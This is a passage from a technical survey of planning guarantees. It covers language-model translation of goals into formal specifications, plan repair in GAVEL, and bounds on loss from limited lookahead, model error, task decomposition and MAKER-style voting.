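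However, each model also wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that the domain could not express. One such request was to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes. If a translator rejects this request, the user at least learns that something is wrong, but if it drops the time limit, the planner receives a solvable problem and may return an optimal plan that takes an hour.

#### Instructions about order and timing

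Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements such as "always stay out of the corridor until the door is open". An LTL formula combines basic statements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can build a controller that satisfies the formula in a model of the system.

Here too, a valid formula may have the wrong meaning. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for this translation, 93.7% of outputs were grammatical and 96.8% of those were satisfiable, meaning some sequence of events would make them true. Only 27.8% of all outputs were equivalent to the intended formula.

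General-purpose models now do better, though on a different test. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas and described each in English in four ways. Without examples, Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the descriptions correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some of the apparent errors came from faults in the English. After reviewers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, the average success rate rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

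A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong things. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. "Eventually do the first, and after that eventually do the second" captures the structure, but the translator must also match "bookbag" to the system's term "backpack" and "shipping" to "loading_dock". The paper's method picks each term from a list of the system's objects and actions, and its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones 95.5% of the time. The list guarantees that every term exists, but the method could still pick the wrong dock in a warehouse with two.

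### GAVEL and errors in the plan

A system can let the language model write the plan and then check it, instead of handing the whole problem to a classical planner. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for household robots. It keeps a graph of the rooms, the objects and the relations between them, such as "the potato is inside the fridge", and a model of nine basic actions, including going to an object, grasping it and opening a container.

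GAVEL applies the plan to the graph one action at a time and stops at the first action whose conditions do not hold. Often the failed condition determines the correction. If the robot is too far away to grasp an object, GAVEL inserts a move. If the object is in a closed fridge, GAVEL inserts actions to go to the fridge and open it, and later adds one to close it. When the action model implies no correction, GAVEL describes the problem to the language model and requests a new plan.

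Wang and colleagues tested each part separately on 100 long tasks, using two small language models.

| Language model | Alone | With feedback only | With graph repair only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 91.8% |

Graph repair needed one language model call per task, while feedback alone needed about three. GAVEL also helped larger models. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%.

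However, the graph could not replace the language model. A planner that worked only from differences between the current graph and the goal graph completed 60.2% of 500 instructions. It failed on every instruction that required an appliance, because it could not infer from the difference between a dirty plate and a washed plate that the robot should run the dishwasher.

An action model can catch a missing step, an impossible action or a door left open, but not a mistaken goal, because GAVEL checks the plan against a goal that another small language model extracted from the instruction. If the instruction says "table" and the extracted goal says "counter", GAVEL will accept a plan that leaves the potato on the counter. Of the 38 failures that remained in the 500-instruction test with Qwen3-8B, 21 came from extracting the wrong objects and only 5 from plans that the robot could not execute.

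GAVEL also gives no suboptimality bound. Its robot travelled about 78 metres per instruction, compared with 56 for a reference planner that knew where everything was. This gap was measured on these tasks and could be larger on others.

### Checking the translation itself

Zuo and colleagues' equivalence test can prove that a translation is correct, but only by comparing it with a correct file, and a user who already had that file would not need the translation. Other checks have to rely on the instruction and the user.

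A language model critic requires the fewest resources of the options, but its verdicts are not proofs. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of the GPT-4.1-mini critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

Back-translation turns the formal goal back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules that replace each operator with a standard English phrase, so the resulting sentence follows the formula closely even if the first translation was bad. A language model might instead restore what the formula had lost, and the user would then approve something the planner never received. Even with fixed rules, the user has to notice what is missing. For example, a faithful description of the rover file would include the goal but not the minimising of recharges.

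*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a factory system that asks the user for confirmation at two points. The user confirms the formal goal before the solver runs and, if no plan exists, must approve any change to the model of the factory. Without the second confirmation, a language model could make an impossible request solvable by changing the facts in the factory model. All four solvable requests and all five cases that needed changes to the factory model ended in plans, but these nine cases are too few to show how often users approve a mistake.

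A user can also look at example plans. If one is unacceptable, the file allows something the user did not want. Finding an acceptable plan is much weaker evidence that the file is right, because the file may still allow unacceptable plans or forbid better ones. Showing the rover's 8-action and 10-action plans side by side would reveal the missing metric only if somebody thought to compare recharges.

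Running plans in a trusted simulator has a similar limit. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tests whether plans from its generated files work in the original environment, but does not claim that the files are equivalent to the originals. The 8-action rover plan would pass such a test, but its certificate would still be for the wrong objective.

The remaining check is to compare separately produced translations. Programs can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, so if an instruction has one meaning and two translations differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because language models do not make independent errors. If they did, two models that were each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong only 1% of the time. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models often reversed the same "if-then" requirement. That kind of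 error turns "if the door opens, the alarm sounds" into "if the alarm sounds, the door opens", and a second model may well produce the same wrong formula.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. A guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification states a property the system should have, and a verifier produces a quantitative assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. In classical planning, the domain file serves as the world model and the goal serves as the specification.

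The world model need not describe everything, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too many effects rather than too few. Even if its predictions are accurate, errors in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that programs can analyse formally, so that the agents can detect and measure departures from a specification. This would strengthen the first part of the guarantee but would not improve the specification itself.

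The main objection is that a verifier can prove that a system satisfies its specification but not that the specification expresses what people want. The rover file shows how a specification can fail to do so even in a tiny problem with a written instruction to compare against. A system that acts in the wider world would need a far longer specification, and nobody would have a reference version to check it against.

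The framework allows two ways to reduce the difficulty. First, a specification can state just a narrow property, such as "never enter a room with a person in it", which is much easier to write and check than a full account of what a household robot should do. Second, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set or a probability distribution of specifications, so a verifier can check a plan against every candidate. As with minimax regret, this helps only if the candidates include the correct specification.

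Neither solution bounds plan quality. A robot that never moves satisfies the rule about rooms, but its regret may be as large as the task allows.

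## Planning with limited depth, few samples and an inexact model

The certificates of classical search need a bound that covers every unexplored plan. A robot choosing its next movement, or a program playing Go, has too many possible futures for that. Such a planner looks a fixed number of steps H ahead, takes the first action of the best plan it finds, and plans again from the next state. It may also estimate probabilities from a few samples and predict the future with a learned model. Each of these shortcuts can make its decisions worse, and the bounds in this section limit how much worse they can be than those of the best policy for the reward the planner received.

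### Stopping after H steps

In this section, g is the discount factor, not the path cost as before. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a plan's discounted reward after its first H steps is at most g^H/(1 − g), which generalizes the earlier limit for 20 steps. With g = 0.95, the discounted reward is at most 20 in total and about 7.2 after step 20.

A planner that ignores everything after step H loses at most this amount, even though it repeats the omission every time it plans. The bound follows from more general results in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018). After its first action, the planner could carry out the remaining H − 1 steps of its old plan and then take any action, which can't lower the total because no reward is negative. Each new plan is therefore at least as good as the rest of the old one, so the planner earns at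 least the total that its first plan counted. The best policy can exceed that total only by the value of the rewards it earns after step H.

At g = 0.95, the possible loss falls below 1 when H reaches 59. If rewards can be negative, the bound is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

### Acting on wrong value estimates

Most planners do not ignore the rest of the future. They add an estimate of the value of the state they reach at step H, meaning the best return obtainable from there, and a neural network often supplies it. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than e. For a planner that looks one step ahead, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, restate a bound by Singh and Yee:

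loss ≤ 2·g·e/(1 − g).

The planner scores each action by its reward plus the discount factor g times the estimated value of the next state. If the estimates are off by at most e, the best action may score g·e too low and another action g·e too high, so the planner can choose an action that is worse by up to 2·g·e. This can happen again at every later step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2·g·e/(1 − g), which is 38 when g = 0.95 and e = 1.

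A loss this large is possible. Suppose an agent is one move away from a state that gives a reward of 2 per step forever. That state is worth 40, and the agent's present state is worth 38 because the rewards start a step later. If the agent estimates both states at 39, each estimate is off by only 1. But staying and moving then both score 0.95 × 39, so the agent may stay. It faces the same tie at every later step, so it may stay forever and earn 0 instead of 38. If returns could not exceed 20, a bound of 38 would not restrict the loss.

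Looking two steps ahead breaks the tie, because a plan that moves at once collects a payment of 2 at the second step. Efroni and colleagues show why depth helps in general. A backup replaces a state's estimate with the best available sum of an immediate reward and g times the estimate for the next state. Since the reward in this sum is exact, each backup multiplies the largest error by at most g. An H-step planner chooses the same action as a one-step planner that has first applied H − 1 backups to its estimates. Its error is therefore at most g^(H−1)·e, and the one-step bound becomes

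loss ≤ 2·g^H·e/(1 − g).

At H = 20, this is about 14. The H-step bound of Sikchi and colleagues divides by 1 − g^H instead, which would give about 1.1. That figure applies to an agent that carries out all 20 steps before replanning, so wrong estimates can mislead it only once every 20 steps. An agent that replans after every step can make a bad choice each time, so the safe figure for it is 14.

Both formulas require e, which is usually unknown because the true values are unknown. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a bound that a program can compute before it acts, even when it cannot fully observe the state. The program needs an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. If these two bounds never differ by more than e, lookahead with either one loses at most e·(2 − g)/(1 − g), or 21 in the example.

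So far the rewards within the H steps have been correct. If they are wrong, a deeper search adds up more of them.

| Steps of lookahead | Bound on the loss when value estimates are wrong by up to 1 | Possible error in a plan's total reward when each reward is wrong by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The right-hand column rises towards 2 and never falls, so deeper lookahead reduces the harm from wrong value estimates but not from a wrong reward. In the three-plan example of the first section, searching further would only make the planner more likely to find the overvalued plan C.

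### Sampling the future

When actions have random outcomes, an exhaustive search must consider every possible next state, and there may be millions. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, needs only a simulator. For each action in the current state, it draws C random next states, and it repeats this from each sampled state down to depth H. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action in each state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that large enough values of C and H bring the policy within any chosen distance of the optimum, and that these values do not depend on the number of states.

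They do depend on the distance and the discount factor, and the number of sampled states grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and C = 10, it multiplies by 20 at each level, reaching 3.2 million at depth 5 and more than 10⁷⁶ at depth 59, the depth that brought the truncation loss below 1.

*Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces* (2019) proves a guarantee of this kind for agents that cannot observe the state directly. The proof first bounds the error of the sampled values and then, much as Singh and Yee did, bounds the loss from acting on them.

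Monte Carlo tree search simulates one line of play at a time from the current state. At each state along the line, it takes the action with the highest average result so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. At the end of the line, it adds the result to the averages of all the actions it took. Promising actions therefore receive most of the simulations, and the search can go much deeper than if it sampled all actions equally. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses a version in which a neural network estimates the value at the end of each line. In language model agents, a learned verifier of single steps can provide this estimate.

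Monte Carlo tree search has a weaker guarantee than sparse sampling. Kocsis and Szepesvári, who proposed its best-known version, UCT, in 2006, proved that the probability of choosing a wrong action tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. This limit does not establish how many simulations are enough. Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that in some trees the number needed grows at least as fast as the exponential of an exponential of the depth.

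In those trees, the best result lies at the end of a long path, and at every step along it the other action offers a decent immediate result. The bonus then makes UCT follow the path at each step only about as often as the logarithm of the number of visits. Leaving constants aside, a million visits to the top of the tree lead to about 14 visits one step along the path, about 3 after two steps and 1 after three. Sparse sampling avoids this problem because it samples all actions equally, which is also why it needs so much computation.

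### Errors in the model

In practice, the simulator is often a model that the agent has learned from data, and its errors accumulate. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) uses in the following form. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most e in total, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The predicted distribution over states may be off by e after one step, 2e after two steps and so on. The expected reward at each step is off by no more than that, and the sum over H steps is at most

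e·H·(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.01, the predicted return may be wrong by 0.45 over 10 steps, about 12 over 50 steps and about 50 over 100 steps, where the maximum return is 100. By the same split of regret as in the first section, the regret from planning with the model can be twice the prediction error.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a similar formula that also includes errors in the reward. A graph world model represents a situation as a network, for example of agents, tools and tasks, and predicts how the network will change after each action. For a fixed plan without discounting, the error in the predicted return is at most

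L·e_F·H·(H − 1)/2 + e_R·H.

Here e_F is the largest error in predicting the next state, L is the most the reward can change per unit of error in the state, and e_R is the largest error of the learned reward. With L = 1, e_F = 0.01 and e_R = 0.1, the reward term is larger for plans of up to 20 steps. At 21 steps both terms equal 2.1, and for longer plans the model term is larger.

The formula assumes that the model does not magnify errors in its input. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2, the error in the predicted state after 20 steps may be about 1.9 instead of 0.2. In Song and Cai's analysis, this multiplier depends partly on the network and tends to be larger when the points have many links.

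Their measurements show that the growth is not inevitable. They trained six kinds of model on simulated networks of 50 points and compared predictions from 1 to 48 steps ahead. The median error rose from 0.58 to 0.99 for a plain graph convolutional network, but was lower at 48 steps than at 1 for the other five models. On star-shaped networks, the plain model's average error rose from 0.11 at one step to about a million at eight.

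The effect on task success was less clear. In simulated agent tasks, the success rate fell from about 0.49 at a horizon of one step to about 0.42 at five, then stayed level up to 20. The drop is close in size to the variation between runs.

### When a shorter horizon is better

Increasing the depth therefore reduces the error from value estimates but may increase the error from the model, and Sikchi and colleagues' H-step bound includes both. Suppose g = 0.95, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01. If value estimates are wrong by up to 2, the bound on the error in scoring a plan rises from 2.1 at one step to 3.2 at twenty, so the shorter search is safer. If they are wrong by up to 5, the longer search is safer because the bound falls from 4.9 to 4.2.

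A planner can also shorten its horizon by discounting the future more heavily than the people who will judge the result. Jiang and co-authors analysed this choice in 2015 for a model built by counting the outcomes of m trials of each action in each state. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate the bound. Let G be the discount factor that people care about and g the one the planner uses, which is no larger than G. With high probability, the loss is at most

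(G − g)/((1 − G)·(1 − g)) + 2·g·u/(1 − g)²,

where u measures the uncertainty of the model and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The left-hand term is the cost of undervaluing the future, and it vanishes when g = G. The right-hand term is the cost of relying on an inexact model, and it grows rapidly as g approaches 1. The table gives their sum for G = 0.95, with u held fixed across the rows for simplicity.

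| Discount factor used in planning | Bound with u = 0.03 | Bound with nine times the data (u = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| 0.90 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.95 | 22.8 | 7.6 |

With less data, planning with a discount factor of 0.90, an effective horizon of about 10 steps, gives a better guarantee than planning with the true discount factor, for which the bound exceeds the highest possible return of 20. The true discount factor is best when there is more data.

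The bound requires far more data than experiments suggest is necessary. For a problem with 10 states and two actions, guaranteeing u = 0.03 for every possible policy at 90% confidence takes about 7,200 trials of each action in each state. Khetarpal and colleagues found the same pattern on a random problem of that size with only 5 to 50 trials. The bound also assumes that the planner knows the true reward, so it supports using a short horizon only to compensate for an inaccurate model.

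Shortening the horizon can also be disastrous. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a greedy action with a reward of 1 and a patient action with a reward of 0. If the agent is ever greedy, it receives a penalty of M at the end. If there are 11 choices and the planner counts only the first 11 rewards, it takes the greedy action every time and finishes with 11 − M. With M = 1,000 that is −989, while a patient agent finishes with 0. Replanning does not help, because the first greedy choice has already triggered the penalty by the time the penalty comes within the horizon.

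Since M can be arbitrarily large, the loss has no upper limit. This is consistent with the truncation bound at the start of the section, which grows with the range of possible rewards, a range that here includes −M. The example shows how much that bound depends on ruling out large late penalties. A value estimate at the end of the horizon would also solve the problem if it took the greedy choice into account. However, Nidadala and Guthi consider programs that learn from short pieces of recorded behaviour. If the penalty never appears in the same piece as the choice that caused it, even unlimited data of this kind may not reveal the connection.

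### Rewards designed for a limited planner

A designer can change the reward instead of the depth. Sorg, Singh and Lewis study this as the optimal reward problem in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. The designer has a true reward but may give the agent a different one to plan with. The optimal reward is the one that leads the agent, with its limited depth and imperfect model, to earn the most true reward on average. A limited planner can sometimes do better with a different reward than with the true one, whereas an unlimited planner with a correct model cannot.

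In their test task, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The true reward is 1 per worm. If the planner looks two steps ahead and the worm is five steps away, every plan scores 0, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. A small extra reward for visiting places it has not been recently would keep the bird moving until a worm was within two steps.

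Sorg and colleagues adjust such extra rewards while the agent runs, repeatedly shifting them in the direction that raises the true reward collected. The adjustment improved the results of shallow planners but made no difference at depth 6, which is just deep enough to cover the longest trip between two worms.

A suitable reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model if the designer can set a separate reward for every combination of observation and action. The proof starts with action scores that would produce the desired behaviour, then works backwards to rewards that lead the planner to calculate exactly those scores with its bad model. These rewards contain the whole solution, so someone has to find that solution first or the agent has to learn it from experience.

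In *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) compare designed rewards with value estimates at the end of the lookahead. In many agents, for every value estimate there is a reward that leads to the same behaviour, but some rewards lead to behaviour that no value estimate can reproduce. They also adapted their method to sparse sampling and UCT.

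A designed reward is a proxy chosen so that its error offsets the planner's limitations. A similar effect arose by accident in the three-plan example, where a sloppy planner had less regret than a perfect one. The benefit may disappear when the planner improves. With the same extra rewards, a deeper planner might visit neglected corners of the grid instead of walking straight to a worm.

#### How large a goal reward must be

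Designers often want a planner to reach a particular state by a deadline, and they may give that state an arbitrarily large reward, such as 9999. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, derive a condition on the size of this reward. If the agent can reach the goal within J steps, g^J times the goal's reward must exceed the total discounted reward of every path that avoids the goal. Suppose J = 10, g = 0.99 and the agent can earn up to 1 per step elsewhere. Ten such steps are worth at most 9.56 after discounting, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, so a goal reward of 10.6 is enough. The proof assumes that the world is deterministic, the model predicts rewards correctly, no reward is negative and the search covers every path.

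The condition ensures that the best plan includes the goal. But the agent that An and colleagues describe takes only the first action of each plan before planning again, so it may never reach the goal. Suppose the goal is one step away, gives a reward of 20 and ends the task, while waiting gives a reward of 1 per step. Going to the goal now scores 20, but waiting for nine steps and then going scores about 26.9, so the agent waits. At the next step it again looks ten steps ahead, makes the same comparison and waits.

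One solution is to shorten the lookahead by one step each time, so that it always ends at the original deadline. If the agent instead keeps looking ten steps ahead, going now scores higher than waiting one step only if the goal reward exceeds 1/(1 − g), which is 100 here.

For several goals ranked by preference, An and colleagues' condition requires each goal's reward to be more than J times that of the next. With three goals and J = 10, rewards of 1,111, 111 and 11 meet this condition. These rewards preserve the ranking in a deterministic world, but they do not measure how much people value each goal. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner with these rewards would choose an 11% chance of achieving the top goal over a certainty of achieving the second.

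## Splitting a task into subtasks

A planner that cannot search deep enough for a whole task can divide it into subtasks, plan each one separately and carry out the plans in turn. This can save a lot of computation. With two actions per step, a 20-step task has about a million possible plans, while two 10-step subtasks have 1,024 each. However, each subtask needs its own goal, and a plan can be the best possible for every one of those goals but still poor for the whole task.

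### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a charger. The near door is 2 steps away, and the route from there to the charger is 10 steps. The far door is 4 steps away, and the rest of the route is 5 steps. If the first subtask is to leave the room in as few steps as possible, the robot takes the near door and reaches the charger in 12 steps, although the route through the far door would have taken 9.

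Thomas Dietterich named these two standards in 2000, when he introduced MAXQ, a framework for learning to act with a hierarchy of subtasks. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own goal, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy with the same division into subtasks earns a higher return on the whole task. The robot's plan through the near door is recursively optimal, and the plan through the far door is hierarchically optimal.

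MAXQ's learning algorithm is designed to find a recursively optimal policy. Recursive optimality is a weaker standard for the whole task than hierarchical optimality, but it makes subtasks reusable. The robot can learn "leave the room" once and use it whatever comes next, whereas the hierarchically optimal exit depends on where the robot is going.

Designers can reduce the loss with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward or penalty that applies only within the subtask and depends on the state in which it ends. If the penalty is 10 for leaving by the near door and 5 for leaving by the far door, the total costs are 12 and 9, so the planner picks the far door. As with the value estimates in a limited lookahead, penalties that are wrong by up to e can make the choice up to 2e worse. If the penalties are instead set at 8 and 7, each is off by 2 and the totals become 10 and 11. The planner then picks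 the near door, and the loss is 3, within the limit of 4.

Even a hierarchically optimal policy is only the best among policies that follow the split. Suppose the room also has a hatch that leads straight to the charger at a cost of 7. If the designer defined "leave the room" as passing through a door, no policy in the hierarchy can use the hatch, however well the robot learns.

### How subtask bounds combine

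A hand-over state is the state in which one subtask ends and the next begins. If the hand-over states are fixed in advance, the additive errors of the subtask plans sum. For example, if each of ten subtask plans is within 3 units of optimal, the whole plan is within 30 units of the best plan through the same hand-over states.

Cost ratios do not grow this way. If every subtask plan costs at most 1.25 times its minimum, the total cost is at most 1.25 times the total minimum. When the ratios differ, the overall ratio is their average weighted by minimum cost. For example, if three subtasks have minimum costs of 10, 20 and 30 and ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1, their plans cost 12, 30 and 33. The total is 75 against a minimum of 60, a ratio of 1.25.

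Cost ratios multiply between the levels of a hierarchy. Suppose an upper planner chooses the hand-over states using costs supplied by a lower planner, and each guarantees a cost of at most 1.1 times the minimum. The supplied costs may be 10% too high, and the upper planner's choice may cost 10% more than the best choice at those costs. The final plan may therefore cost 1.21 times the minimum, or 1.61 times with five such levels.

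The robot's plan can have all three kinds of loss at once. The last row of the table applies if the search guarantees a ratio of 1.25 for each subtask.

| Plan | Cost | Added loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hatch | 7 | 0 | |
| Best plan through a door | 9 | 2 | The split rules out the hatch |
| Best subtask plans through the near door | 12 | 3 | "Leave the room" picks the wrong hand-over state |
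| Subtask plans within the ratio of 1.25 | Up to 15 | Up to 3 | Imperfect search |

The certificate of 1.25 covers only the loss from search. The plan's actual cost may be 15/7 (about 2.1) times the minimum, and the subtask certificates do not bound the other two losses. For example, if the route from the near door to the charger cost 1,000, the optimal plan for "leave the room" would still be the same.

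### Joining solved subproblems

These sums assume that the subtask plans fit together. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inspire or Predict?* that they always do. In one version of their system, a language model proposes an intermediate state, and the classical planner Fast Downward plans first to that state and then from there to the goal. According to Yu and colleagues, if both halves are solvable, the joined plans necessarily solve the whole problem.

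This is true if the second plan starts from the complete state in which the first one ends. But the language model's intermediate state lists only a few key facts. If it includes only the fact that a van is at the depot, the first plan may bring the van there with an empty tank, and a second plan made separately for a van with fuel would fail. The system avoids this error by working out the complete state after each plan and starting the next plan from it.

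A later plan can still undo what an earlier one achieved. Yu and colleagues give an example with three blocks. Block C is on A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C and A on B. If the planner first puts B on C, it then has to remove both blocks to free A. The shortest plan for "A on B" leaves B on the table, so the joined plan runs without an error but achieves only half of the goal. A check for such conflicts shows that C has to come off A first, and the planner can then build the stack in order.

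Yu and colleagues also state a theorem that the system always returns a valid plan. Their argument is that Fast Downward verifies every part, but Fast Downward verifies only that each part reaches its own subgoal. In discussing failures in Depot, a domain about moving and stacking crates, they suggest that plans towards an intermediate state may have disturbed finished subgoals and made the joined plan invalid. The planner could prevent this by adding every finished subgoal to the goals of later subtasks. It could also simulate the joined plan and check that it reaches the full goal, which would at least reveal the failure.

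Splitting made many more problems solvable within three minutes. Fast Downward alone solved 26 of 50 block-stacking problems and 17 of 42 delivery problems. With splitting, it solved 40 and 42, and using the proposed intermediate states raised the block-stacking total to 49. The comparison favours splitting somewhat, because Fast Downward alone had to find optimal plans, while the joined plans have no bound on their cost. On the 13 delivery problems that the language model DeepSeek-R1 solved by itself, its plans were shorter than those of the other methods.

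### MAKER and voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task all the way down to single actions. Their system, MAKER, gives each action to a new call of a language model. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

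Each call receives the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting arrangement. The next call needs no other information about what has happened.

Even a small error rate makes a solution this long fail. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right makes about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore asks the model the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

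To calculate the chance of success, suppose each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Exchanging right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since every winning sequence has such a counterpart, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If the steps are independent, a task of s steps succeeds with probability

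(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 0.9, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/9. For k = 8, a vote goes wrong about once in 43 million steps, so the probability that a million steps all succeed is about 98%.

| Required lead k | Average votes per step | Chance of a million correct steps when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 15% |
| 7 | 8.8 | 81% |
| 8 | 10 | 98% |
| 9 | 11.3 | 99.7% |

Each extra vote in the lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of nine, so a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Larger subtasks lose this advantage. If each call had to produce 100 moves, two calls would rarely return exactly the same correct list. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, reaching the same lead would then cost about 34,000 times as much at p = 0.9.

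In the actual run, MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with k set to 3. The model made roughly one error in a thousand on typical answers, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly all steps were settled after the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

The prompt already contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether language models can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave finding the strategy and splitting the task into steps mostly to future work. Voting would make the model follow a wasteful strategy more reliably, but the resulting plan would be just as wasteful.

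Voting also requires a right answer, and the program must be able to tell when two calls give the same answer. This is easy when both calls move disk 1 to peg 2, but two good paragraphs will almost never match word for word, so neither gains a lead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could group answers that mean the same thing, but its mistakes would then affect the vote. Some steps, such as choosing which of two customers to disappoint, may have no single right answer.

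### Correlated errors

The formula for MAKER assumes that errors on different steps are independent, and that repeated votes on the same step are too. Correlation between steps is often harmless, but voting can become useless if the votes on a step are correlated.

#### Errors on different steps

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, say that positive correlation between steps makes the chance of completing a task fall faster than independence predicts. For a task of T steps, each with an error rate ε, they give an upper limit on this chance of

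exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2),

where ρε² is the covariance between errors on two different steps. A positive ρ therefore lowers the limit.

Perfectly correlated errors show that the formula is wrong. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% error rate, and the errors are independent, all the steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the steps instead all succeed or all fail together, each still has a 1% error rate, but the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. The covariance is then 0.01 × 0.99, and the formula limits the chance of success to about 2 in 10²².

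For two steps, the chance that both succeed is exactly (1 − ε)² plus the covariance, so positive correlation always helps. With more steps, correlations between pairs do not determine the chance that all succeed, but that chance is at least as high as under independence when the correlation comes from a common cause that makes all steps harder or easier together. For 100 steps with an error rate of 1% each, the chance that all succeed can range from 0% to 99%. It is 0% when errors never occur together, since one step then always fails. Santos (2026) also points out in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* that dependence can move joint accuracy in either direction, and that joint accuracy rises when errors cluster on the same hard cases.

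Khanal and colleagues explain the supposed fall in completion by saying that a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if every step has to be right, the task fails at the first error, and later errors do not change the outcome. Persistent confusion matters in tasks where the agent could have corrected its mistake. Completion can also fall quickly because later steps are harder, for instance when the record of earlier steps becomes too long for the model to use well.

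Their experiments, with ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, give mixed evidence of a fast decline. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four independent short ones predicts that it would complete 33% of long tasks, but it completed only 22.2%. The same calculation for DeepSeek V3 predicts about 74%, and it completed 84.8%. Averaged over all ten models, the prediction is about 46% and the result was 50.5%, so completion fell slightly less than predicted. These comparisons depend on the assumption that a long task is equivalent to four short ones.

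#### Errors on repeated votes

Voting corrects errors only if the model gives different answers when asked again. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on a task of a million steps. The first has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any step, so the formula applies and a lead of k = 8 is enough. The second always answers 90% of the steps correctly and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the rest. Its votes are unanimous on every step, so it gets 100,000 steps wrong for any value of k.

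A single step where the model usually gives the wrong answer can break the guarantee. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by 8 selects the right answer only about 4% of the time. Raising the required lead, k, makes this worse, because voting then selects the model's most frequent answer more reliably. The guarantee therefore requires the right answer to be the most frequent one at every step, which high average accuracy does not ensure.

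Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps before the full run. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step had an error both times. This is encouraging, but it cannot rule out rare steps that fail every time. If 300 steps in every million always produced the same wrong answer, a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

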